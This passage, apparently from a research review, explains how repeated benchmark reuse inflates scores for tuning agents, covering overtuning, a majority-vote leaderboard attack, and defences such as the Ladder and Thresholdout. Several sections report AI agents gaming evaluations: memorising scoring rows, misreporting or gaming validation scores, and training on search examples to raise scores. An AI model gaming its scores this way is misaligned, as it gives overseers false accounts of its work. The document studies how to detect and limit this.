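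They attribute most of the gap between the estimated 1.30 points and the measured 0.27 to the shared test data. The estimate was also high because it assumed 40 candidates, while the typical search in the rerun reached 16, and because it used the approximation √(2 ln k), which is well above E(k) for small k. Using E(16) instead would reduce the estimate to about 0.85 points, still three times what they measured. Part of the remaining gap comes from comparing the best score with the score of an already well-chosen model rather than the average candidate's.

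Even a bias of 0.27 points can matter when competing systems score almost the same. In the original comparison, ORCETRA's median lead over the better of its two competitors was only 0.10 points. In the rerun, choosing by test score instead of validation score raised the share of data sets on which ORCETRA came first from 32.7% to 37.5%.

### How much of a lead is real

Suppose the true quality of the recipes varies with standard deviation t, and the noise in each score has standard deviation s. The observed scores then have variance t² + s², of which only t² reflects real differences. If both follow a bell curve, the real share of a recipe's lead over the average recipe is, on average,

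t² / (t² + s²)

With t = 1 point and s = 1.58 points, as on a 1,000-question test, the share is 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 29%. A recipe that scores 4 points above the average of all trials is probably only a little over 1 point better than average. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

The table shows what happens to the winner of 100 trials when t is 1 point and the errors are independent.

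| Questions in the test | Noise (s) | Winner's observed lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 23.0 points | 0.3 | 22.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 points | 4.7 points | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.8 points | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The 10,000-question test shows the smallest apparent gain but finds a better recipe than the shorter tests do. The best of the 100 recipes would be about 2.5 points better than average. The 10,000-question search gets most of that improvement, while the 30-question search gets almost none.

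Correlation between scores makes the search more reliable, because noise that the recipes share doesn't change their ranking. With c = 0.5, the real share on the 1,000-question test rises from 29% to 44%. Variation between training seeds makes the search less reliable. If retraining the same recipe shifts its score by 2 points, the real share can't exceed 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, however many questions the test has. Only training the promising recipes more than once reduces that noise.

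*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested the shrinkage formula on models that rewrite their own instructions, which takes much less compute than training. Hu and Tang picked the best of four rewrites by its score on a small set of questions, then measured its lead over the average rewrite on other questions. When the small set had 16 questions, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its lead, depending on the model and task. Across sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 6 percentage points on average. This was a favourable test because Hu and Tang estimated t and s from the same experiment. When a loop estimated them from its own scores as it ran, the average error was 10 points.

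Hu and Tang also calculate what happens when a loop keeps any change that improves the measured score, as autoresearch does. A change that truly lowers the score by one standard error of the comparison will look like an improvement about 16% of the time by luck. In those cases, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the loop records a gain of about half a standard error even though the model got worse. If most of an agent's ideas are bad, a good part of its "kept improvements" may be harmful changes like these.

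### Inflated scores and wrong choices

Shrinkage lowers the winner's estimated performance, but it doesn't change the ranking if every score is equally noisy. An inflated score doesn't make the model worse if the search still picks the best recipe. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing between treatments in randomised experiments, separates the overestimate of the chosen treatment from the loss caused by choosing the wrong one.

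Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot's 2010 paper on overfitting in model selection described both problems in machine learning. In their experiments with artificial data, validation scores kept improving while results on new data got worse. They argued that the damage can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms, as *Decision System Engineering* notes. But they didn't define a measure of this damage, and their evidence from real data was limited.

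Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, supply the definitions. They work with error rates, so lower is better. At any point in a search, the leader is the recipe with the lowest validation error so far. For the final leader, they define three quantities:

- meta-overfitting = its true error − its validation error
- overtuning = its true error − the lowest true error of any recipe that has led the search
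- test regret = its true error − the lowest true error of any recipe tried.

Suppose three recipes take the lead in turn, with validation errors of 30%, 25% and 24% and true errors of 32%, 27% and 29%. The final validation error understates the true error by 5 points. Overtuning is 2 points, because the final recipe replaced one with a true error of 27%. If another recipe had a true error of 26% but never led because of an unlucky validation error of 28%, test regret is 3 points.

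Inflated scores can lead to a wrong choice only if the amount of inflation differs between recipes. If every recipe's validation error were 5 points too low, the ranking would still be correct and there would be no overtuning.

To compare searches on different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first recipe. The result, relative overtuning, is 0.4 in the example, because the second leader improved the true error by 5 points and the search then lost 2 of them. A value of 1 means the search lost everything it had gained. A value above 1, which they call severe overtuning, means it ended with a worse recipe than it started with.

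They then reanalysed seven large collections of published tuning runs, all based on random search or fixed grids. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% had lost less than a tenth of their gain. About 10% had severe overtuning. One collection, FCNet, where each search covered 62,208 settings of a small neural network, had almost no overtuning. In two others, more than half of the runs had some overtuning and over 15% had severe overtuning.

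These percentages leave out about 38.5% of the runs, in which no leader improved the true score by at least 0.001 over the first recipe, because the ratio is unstable or undefined there. A search that only lowered the true score would be left out too, so the 10% doesn't include every search that ended below its starting point.

Overtuning is also not a reason to avoid tuning. Schneider and colleagues compare two imaginary searches. The first tries only one recipe, which has a true error of 35%. The second tries ten and ends with one that has a true error of 22%, after passing up one with 20%. Only the second search overtunes, but it still produces a much better model.

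Agents can do considerably worse when they choose the wrong attempt. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an agent made several independent attempts at machine learning competitions, and the attempt with the best validation score became its entry. These entries reached an average percentile of 64.2, while the attempts with the best test scores reached 71.0. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller than 6.8 points, because the best test score is also the highest of several noisy scores. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That increase also had other causes, including validation scores that agents had misreported or gamed.

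MIPROv2, a program that searches a largely fixed list of candidate instructions for good ones, had both problems in one of Hu and Tang's experiments. The task was to sort bank customers' questions into categories. The instructions it chose scored 5 points higher than the original ones on 16 validation questions, but 1.6 points lower on 600 new questions.

### What reduces overtuning

Schneider and colleagues looked for causes in 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, on ten classification tasks. They varied the amount of data, the score and the validation method, and compared optimisers in shorter searches of 250 trials. One validation method was cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five times, each time holding out a different part for validation. The percentages below follow from the coefficients of their statistical models.

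| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | −47% | −34% |
| Five rounds of five-part cross-validation instead of one validation set | −38% | −39% |
| Log loss instead of accuracy as the score | +25% | −54% |
| HEBO instead of random search | +9% | −26% |
| SMAC3 instead of random search | +21% | −23% |

More trials raised the odds of overtuning at first, but the effect levelled off. The type of model mattered more. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

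Log loss measures how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, whereas accuracy counts only whether the answer was right. Bits per byte, the score in autoresearch, is a form of log loss. This suggests that autoresearch may lose less performance from picking the wrong model than an agent that tunes for accuracy on multiple-choice tests. However, Schneider's team studied much smaller models, mostly on tabular data.

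HEBO and SMAC3 are Bayesian optimisers, which predict the scores of untried recipes from earlier results. They overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less when they did. HEBO's final choices were also closer than random search's to the best recipe each had tried, but for SMAC3 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these optimisers may smooth out some of the noise because they learn from many scores.

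More data and repeated cross-validation were the most dependable remedies. But five rounds of five-part cross-validation require training 25 models for every trial, which is feasible for a small table of data but rarely for a language model. Adding questions or sampling several answers to each one usually takes less compute. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, four answers per question halve the variance of the score. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

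Other remedies had mixed results. Drawing a new split between training and validation data for every trial slightly increased overtuning overall, but it helped in searches that used a single validation set and scored models by how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones. Stopping the search early helped slightly, but it can end the search before it finds a better recipe.

Julien-Charles Lévesque found in 2018 that one obvious solution, choosing the winner on an additional data set, made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. A confirmation set also takes data away from the search. If it is large enough, it gives a fair estimate of how good the winner is, but it can't recover a better recipe that the search passed over.

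## How much damage can repeated use of the same benchmark do in theory?

In the worst case, repeated use makes a benchmark's scores meaningless. On a test of 1,000 yes/no questions, someone who knows nothing about the subject and sees only total scores can reach about 60% after 100 submissions and 79% after 1,000. Keeping the best of 1,000 random answer sheets would give only about 55%. The extra inflation comes from adaptive reuse, which means using earlier scores to choose what to submit next.

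Researchers developed much of this theory for competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions many times and a public leaderboard shows their scores. A tuning agent with a search set is in much the same position.

### Fixed and adaptive trials

Suppose somebody writes down k recipes before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the chance of a score on n questions being more than ε away from the expected score is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k scores is that far off is at most k times as large. For all k scores to be accurate with probability 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to allow a margin of

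ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin of error that covers every recipe's score is 6.4 points for 100 recipes, 8.0 for 10,000 and 9.4 for a million. (The best of 100 equally good recipes scores only about 4 points too high on average, but the margin is larger because it covers all 100 scores at once 95% of the time.) The margin grows roughly as √(log k / n) for k recipes and n questions, so adding more fixed trials does little harm.

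This argument fails if the second recipe depends on the first one's score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains why by drawing the search as a tree. The first model can get anything from 0 to n questions right, so there are n + 1 possible scores, and the agent might respond to each with a different second model. Each of those has n + 1 possible scores too. After k rounds, the tree contains up to (n + 1)ᵏ models that the agent could have submitted, and the margin has to cover all of them. Putting (n + 1)ᵏ in place of k gives a margin of roughly

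ε = √(k ln(n + 1) / (2n))

On 1,000 questions, the margin is about 19 points for 10 trials and 59 points for 100. A 59-point margin is useless on a test where guessing gets 50%. Ignoring the logarithm, the margin now grows as √(k/n), so the number of trials matters far more than before.

### The majority-vote attack

A large margin doesn't prove that anyone can produce such a large error. But Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a simple attack whose error does grow as √(k/n). The version below follows code from Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, and uses 100 answer sheets on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions:

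1. Fill in all 100 sheets at random.
2. Submit them and write down the scores, most of which will be between 47% and 53%.
3. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below half, so that a sheet with 48% becomes one with 52%.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the 100 sheets now give, and submit the result.

The final sheet should score about 60%. To see why, start with a single random sheet, whose score has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 1.58 points. The average distance from 50%, in either direction, is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times the standard error, or 1.26 points. After step 3 no sheet scores below 50%, so each sheet has, on average, a 51.26% chance of being right on any given question.

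That is a tiny advantage, but the vote adds it up over many sheets. Among k sheets, the number of correct votes on a question is on average 0.4k/√n above half, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second puts the average 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations above the level needed for a majority. The expected score is therefore

Φ(0.8√(k/n))

where Φ is again the share of the bell curve to the left of a value. For k = 100 and n = 1,000, this is Φ(0.25), or 60%. On new questions the final sheet would get 50%, because it is still a vote among people who are guessing, so to speak.

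| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

When k is much smaller than n, the gain is close to 0.32√(k/n), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the gain. Blum and Hardt's original version throws away the sheets that score below 50% instead of reversing them, and would reach about 57% with 100 sheets.

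The attack needs very little adaptivity, because the attacker can prepare all 100 random sheets in advance and only the final submission depends on any scores.

### Which kinds of tuning come close to it

The attacker must control individual answers and get fairly exact scores, but doesn't need to see the questions. Rounding the scores slightly does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt's theorem still holds if each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, that is 3.2 percentage points. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which introduces a much smaller error.

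More answer options make the attack harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of submissions needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of options. They also attacked ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, starting from a model that was right about 75% of the time. Their best attack used the model's predictions to narrow the options for each image to the most likely categories, and gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. The yes/no formula gives 10 points for the same number of submissions and test images.

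An attacker who starts from a good model also has less to gain. Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions and guesses the other 300. If the attacker knows which 300 those are, 100 submissions would raise the score from 85% to about 90%, which is half the gain an attacker starting with no knowledge would get.

Trying 100 learning rates is very different from this attack. Each learning rate applies to the whole training run, so changing it shifts many answers at once, and the agent can't choose which. The resulting models also resemble each other much more than random answer sheets do. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that models' predictions agree much more than their accuracy alone would imply. Most of the inflation from such a search should therefore be ordinary selection bias.

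Ensembles, in which several models vote on each answer, are much closer to the attack. If an agent trains 100 models and lets only those with good search scores vote, it follows Blum and Hardt's recipe with trained models in place of random sheets. Checkpoint merging, which averages the parameters of several saved models, can have a similar effect if the agent picks the checkpoints by score, although the averaged model doesn't take an exact majority vote. Both methods can also make the model really more capable, because averaging cancels out mistakes that the models don't share, so a higher score after merging isn't by itself a sign of overfitting.

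Choosing training data from individual errors may be the riskiest of these, because the agent learns much more than a total score. On a yes/no test, a single marked answer sheet reveals every correct answer. Changing a language model's answers is harder than changing those on an answer sheet, but an agent can still push particular answers in a known direction by adding training examples similar to the questions the model missed. The search score will rise whether this fixes a real weakness or only improves the answers to those questions.

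### The Ladder

One defence is to tell the agent less. There are limits to how well this can work if the agent expects an accurate score for every trial. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can keep giving accurate answers to many more than n² adaptive queries. Their own method, the Ladder, avoids the problem by promising only an accurate score for the best model so far. In terms of scores where higher is better, it works like this:

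1. Choose a step size η, for example 2 points, and start with a best released score of zero.
2. When a model arrives, compute its score on the search set without showing it to the agent.
3. If this beats the best released score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, release it and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, release the old best score again.

Scores can't go above 100%, so with a step of 2 points the Ladder can release at most about 50 improvements, however many models the agent submits. In the majority-vote attack, most random sheets would get no score of their own, and the attacker couldn't tell which ones to reverse. The number of different histories the agent could see is also far smaller than (n + 1)ᵏ. Using this, Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable step size the released score stays within roughly

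(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the best true score so far, up to a constant factor, whatever strategy the agent uses. The number of trials now appears only inside a logarithm.

By the theorem's formula, the guarantee requires roughly 280,000 questions to keep the released score within 5 points of the true score over 100 trials, with 95% confidence. Few language model benchmarks are close to that size. If the 100 trials are fixed in advance, about 1,700 questions are enough.

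The Ladder did better in simulations than this bound suggests. Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard that used 4,000 yes/no labels, and adapted the attack so that the vote counted only sheets that had improved the released score. The ordinary leaderboard showed a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the best of k random sheets. Each time a random sheet sets a new record, the next record becomes less likely, so the attacker soon stops learning.

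They also used the Ladder to rerun a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The rankings barely changed, and the few shifts within the top ten were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows that the Ladder did little harm to a leaderboard that was already reliable, but not whether it would have corrected one distorted by overfitting.

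For these experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the step size automatically. It releases a new score only if the improvement is larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new model and the current best. If two models differ on 100 of 1,000 questions, the new one has to score about 1 point higher. This version is easier to use, but the proof doesn't cover it.

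This protection would give a tuning agent less feedback. The agent couldn't tell a change that almost helped from one that did serious harm, and it would have to combine several small improvements before seeing any change in its score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes an even stricter version that returns only one bit per trial. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use test data only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following the Ladder without knowing it. Autoresearch follows it only in part, since it keeps any improvement, however small, and the agent sees every score.

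In 2017, Hardt exploited a weakness in the original Ladder. An attacker who is sure of some answers can get them wrong on purpose at first and then correct a few at a time. Each correction helps the next random answer sheet beat the record, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores. Hardt's improved version, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the released score. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error on n questions shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), which at 100,000 questions means 1.0 point instead of 2.2. In simulations, noise about three times the standard error of a score stopped most of the majority-vote attack. On 1,000 questions, that noise is nearly 5 points, which is larger than many of the improvements a tuning agent seeks.

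### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a defence that answers every query until a budget runs out. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. Its owner sets a threshold T, an amount of noise and a budget B. For each model, Thresholdout then does the following:

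1. Compute the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus a little random noise, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with fresh noise added, draw new noise for the threshold and reduce the budget by one.
4. Once the budget is zero, stop answering.

As long as the training and holdout scores agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set, since anyone can compute the training score. When they disagree, the noise ensures that replacing one holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer, so the analyst can't use the answers to work out individual labels. Adding noise this way comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data.

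Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the analyst has overfitted the training set B times. Apart from constants and a further logarithm, the holdout set needs

(ln(k/β) / τ²) × √B

examples. The first factor is what k fixed trials would need, so the price of adaptivity is the factor √B. It depends on how often the analyst overfits and hardly at all on the number of trials.

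The constants in the proof are very large, however. Keeping 100 answers accurate to within 5 points at 95% confidence requires over five million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend these settings for direct use, and they chose much weaker protection for their experiments.

One experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a random yes/no label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest in a weighted vote based only on their signs. This is close to the majority-vote attack, with attributes in place of answer sheets. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. When the analyst could access the holdout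 set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting to it disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

A language model's training text usually doesn't provide a score comparable to a benchmark score. But the proof works with any other source of a first estimate, so one could split the benchmark questions into an open set and a guarded set. The agent would tune on the open set and use up some of the budget whenever that set gave a misleading score. The split would leave the agent with fewer questions to learn from, and the agent would have to stop or get fresh questions when the budget ran out.

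### Why the bounds don't predict what an agent will do

The √(k/n) bound covers every strategy that relies on scores alone, however impractical. It depends only on the number of trials (k) and questions (n), so it is the same for an agent that looks for sound training methods and one that hunts for quirks in the test. The bound assumes that the agent can't read the answers, since an agent that can may reach a perfect score in one trial.

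Real agents can differ this much under identical conditions. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* gave two agents the same task on recordings of Quran recitation, with the same loop and no supervision. One kept to general solutions even when this lowered its score. The other pushed the error as low as it could by any available means, including memorising the rows used for scoring. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs. The memorising stopped when the researchers added a paragraph to the instructions telling the agents about a held-out split.

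## Do tuning agents overfit to their benchmarks in practice?

Tuning agents have overfitted very little in experiments where they saw only total scores from a search set of 5,000 or more examples. They overfitted badly when they could read the search data and had instructions to maximise the score by any means. Agents that enter Kaggle competitions often fail to submit their best model, and researchers disagree about whether overfitting or unreliable scoring is the cause.

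Overfitting has a narrow meaning in this work: the score drops on fresh data of the same kind.

### What happened when people reused test sets

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for about ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They followed the original procedures closely, taking images from the same sources and reusing the original labelling instructions.

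Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance can't explain drops this large, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. So either researchers had overfitted to the old images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated the two by comparing many models. Later models came from more rounds of tuning, so they should have overfitted more. If 3 of every 10 points of progress came from overfitting, a model that was 10 points better on the old test would be only 7 points better on a new one of equal difficulty. In fact, the later models' lead grew. With accuracy in percent, the best-fitting lines were

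CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a 10-point lead on the old ImageNet test became a lead of about 11 points on the new one. The models also kept almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores.

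This is good evidence that the progress was real, but it doesn't rule out all overfitting. If overfitting had inflated every model's old score by two points, the results would look the same as if the new images were harder. A harder test can also spread the models further apart, which could hide a small amount of overfitting in the later models.

Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random into a public and a private part, so the private examples are no harder than the public ones. Entrants submit answers for all of the examples without knowing which are which, and see only their public scores until the competition ends. Later in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

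Most of the competitions studied showed little or no overfitting. The most striking case is a competition to predict voting outcomes, which had 35,247 submissions and only 696 public examples. On a yes/no test of that size, a majority-vote attack using that many random answer sheets would reach a nearly perfect public score. But public and private scores agreed closely, even among the top tenth of submissions. One reason may be that the submissions came from many entrants, none of whom saw all the scores.

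Roelofs and colleagues did find some signs of overfitting. For the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. In most of these competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would predict, and most common among the top submissions, but the gaps were only about one percentage point.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger differences, and all five had unusual data. One had a split that wasn't random, and another used brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had only 90 public examples, one had only 100 private examples, and one had 209 of each. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for competitions scored by accuracy, although they say this needs more study.

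One explanation for the mild results is that competing models make similar errors. If two models give the same answer on 85% of the images, chance can separate their scores only on the remaining 15%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that this similarity lets a test set be reused more before models overfit to it, both in theory and in experiments with image classifiers. Models that agree on 85% of images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, which leaves room for progress. Better models also tend to agree more, so overfitting can become harder as a field advances. It isn't clear whether this applies equally outside image recognition.

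### Passing on a recipe in 32 tokens

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu of Amazon tested a different explanation on agents. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the winning recipe is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. Such a list can't contain much information about the particular examples in the search set, so if another engineer can rebuild the model from it alone, the model's success can't depend on many details of those examples.

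People can't forget what they have seen, so it is hard to test this on them. An agent can start afresh. The experiment used three agents, all running on Claude Opus:

1. The explorer edits a training script, trains a model and gets its total score on the search set, for up to several hundred trials. It never sees the search examples.
2. Each time the explorer sets a new best score, a compressor reads its logs and code and describes the recipe in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32.
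3. A reproducer gets the description and the training data, but no search data, code or logs. It writes its own training script and isn't allowed to tune anything.
4. The researchers score the reproducer's model on the search set and on a confirmation set that no agent has seen.

Other agents could check the description for gaps up to four times before the compressor finished it, but the reproducer got only the final text. One description of how to classify the sentiment of film reviews named a small pretrained language model and gave a learning rate, a batch size and three other settings. For a language model trained from scratch, the compressor wrote the recipe in abbreviations that would mean little to most people.

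The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two image recognition tasks, image generation, language modelling and predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. The search sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except the one for language modelling, which had five million tokens.

The explorer's scores on the search set and the confirmation set stayed close together on all eight datasets, which is the most direct evidence that the agents weren't overfitting. At 32 tokens, the reproducers also matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints (trials that set a new best score). Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, and doubling the length to 64 tokens didn't reduce the number of failures.

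The language model recipe had about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. It was compressed into descriptions of several lengths, and five reproducers tried each length. The results did not get much worse until the description was cut from 16 tokens to 8, which left no room for the batch size and two details of the network.

However, Bertran and colleagues used a loose standard for a match. They counted a reproducer as successful if the explorer's score was no more than 5% better in relative terms, so a reproducer at 90% accuracy would match an explorer at 94%. In bits per byte, a 5% margin is larger than the 2.8% gain from Karpathy's first overnight run.

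On two datasets, a reproducer with no description would probably have passed. As a check, Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers a blank description, and these reproducers scored 91.1% on the film reviews and 79.2% on the census records. Both scores are within the 5% margin of the best models that explorers found in a later version of the experiment, which scored 94.3% and 81.9%. These two datasets supplied 8 of the 38 successes. The synthetic gene data are a better test, because reproducers with a blank description scored 61.8% there and the best model scored 74.9%.

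The search sets were also large enough to keep ordinary selection bias small. On 5,000 images, a model with 94% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.34 points. If 300 equally good recipes had errors with a correlation of 0.5, the best score would be only about 0.7 points too high on average. So the experiment shows that repeated use added little to an already small bias, but it can't show what would happen on a test with 200 questions.

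Another possible weakness is that Claude may have seen parts of the datasets in its own training, since most of them are public. For most tasks, the researchers made the confirmation set by splitting the standard test data in half, so memorised answers would raise the scores on both halves and leave no gap between them. Bertran and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did worse with very short descriptions. The explorers also showed no overfitting on the gene data, which the researchers had generated themselves.

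### One bit of feedback per trial

In a second experiment, the explorer learned after each trial only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. This restriction is a stricter form of Blum and Hardt's Ladder.

Over three runs per dataset, the explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with full scores on the confirmation sets of all eight datasets. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between very different approaches, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes/no answer. Exact scores may matter more late in a search, when the remaining gains come from many small adjustments.

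One-bit feedback also makes it possible to prove a margin of error for the final model's score. That margin grows with the logarithm of the number of different histories the agent could have seen, and there are far fewer possible histories with one bit per trial than with full scores.

Suppose the search has at most T trials and the agent has just made its jth improvement. The first trial always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The other j − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 trials, so the number of possible histories is at most

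N = (T − 1)! / [(j − 1)! (T − j)!]

If K is the largest number of improvements allowed and δ is the permitted chance of error, then with probability 1 − δ every best-so-far model's score is within

ε = √(ln(2NK/δ) / (2n))

of its expected score, where n is the number of examples in the search set. The researchers must fix T and K before the search starts.

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 trials and 7 improvements, and used δ = 0.05. The number of possible histories grows from one at the first improvement to about 14 million at the seventh, which is only 24 bits of information. With n = 5,000, the margin grows from ±2.4 to ±4.7 points over the same range. Under the rougher count for full scores, 50 adaptive trials would need a margin of about 21 points.

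Many language model benchmarks have far fewer than 5,000 questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 448, and model developers often report results on a subset of 198 called GPQA Diamond. The table applies the same formula to benchmarks of different sizes.

| Questions | Margin at the first improvement | Margin at the seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (AIME 2024) | ±31 points | ±61 points |
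| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | ±12 points | ±24 points |
| 448 (GPQA) | ±8 points | ±16 points |
| 1,000 | ±5.3 points | ±10.5 points |
| 5,000 | ±2.4 points | ±4.7 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.8 points | ±1.5 points |

If an agent's seventh improvement on GPQA scored 60%, the theorem would guarantee only that the true score lies between 44% and 76%. That range is too wide to confirm most of the gains people look for in tuning. Reducing the margin to 2 points either way at the seventh improvement would require a benchmark of about 28,000 questions.

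The actual error will usually be much smaller than these margins. On the five classification tasks, the search and confirmation scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The formula also assumes an accuracy of 50%, which is the worst case. Bertran and colleagues derived a tighter version for scores closer to 0% or 100%. For a model that scores 94% on 5,000 images, it narrows the margin from ±4.7 points to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above. The tighter version would help much less on a hard benchmark where models get about half the questions right.

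The 32-token descriptions give a much weaker guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible descriptions that the margin is about 20 points for 5,000 examples. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues say the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real descriptions use a small technical vocabulary.

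A short message could in principle hold many of the answers to a small benchmark. Thirty-two tokens can carry about 530 bits. The answer key to GPQA, with four options per question, takes only 896 bits, so a message of that length could hold more than half of it. The same message could hold only about a tenth of a set of 5,000 yes/no labels. No compressor in the experiment did anything like this, but a short description clearly protects better against overfitting when the search set is large.

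### When the agent can read the search data

Bertran, Roth and Wu then tried to make the agents overfit. They put the search examples and their labels in the explorer's workspace and told it that its only objective was to maximise the score on them and that earlier agents had done very well. On five of the eight tasks, they also used a smaller search set. For CIFAR-10, they cut the set from 5,000 images to 200 and deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training and search images.

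The agents overfitted on a large scale. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the search score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the confirmation score. Early in a run, the two scores usually rose together. Then the agent discovered it could train on the search examples, and the search score kept rising while the confirmation score stalled or fell.

On every task, the agents found some way to train on the search examples. They fine-tuned the model on them, mixed them into the training data, or finished with a phase of training on nothing else. They used this last method even on two tasks with search sets of the original size, language modelling and image generation. So this kind of overfitting doesn't require a small search set if the agent can read the data.

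Next, the compressor described the recipes in at most 128 tokens, and reproducers without access to the search data tried to match the results. If a gain comes from training on the search examples, a reproducer without them should fail to match it. The test counted as failed if the explorer's search score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
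|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and raised six false alarms. This is impressive, but the overfitting was extreme. The test ignores differences below 5%, so an agent that gained two points by adapting to quirks of the search set would pass, and such an agent wouldn't have been counted as overfitted anyway.

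False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. Overfitting affected more than a third of the checkpoints in this experiment, so 86% of the alarms were correct. If only one recipe in 20 had overfitted and the test worked equally well, only about 36% of the alarms would be correct. A failed reproduction would still be a good reason to look at the code, since the compressor may have left out an important detail.

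### The dispute over Kaggle agents

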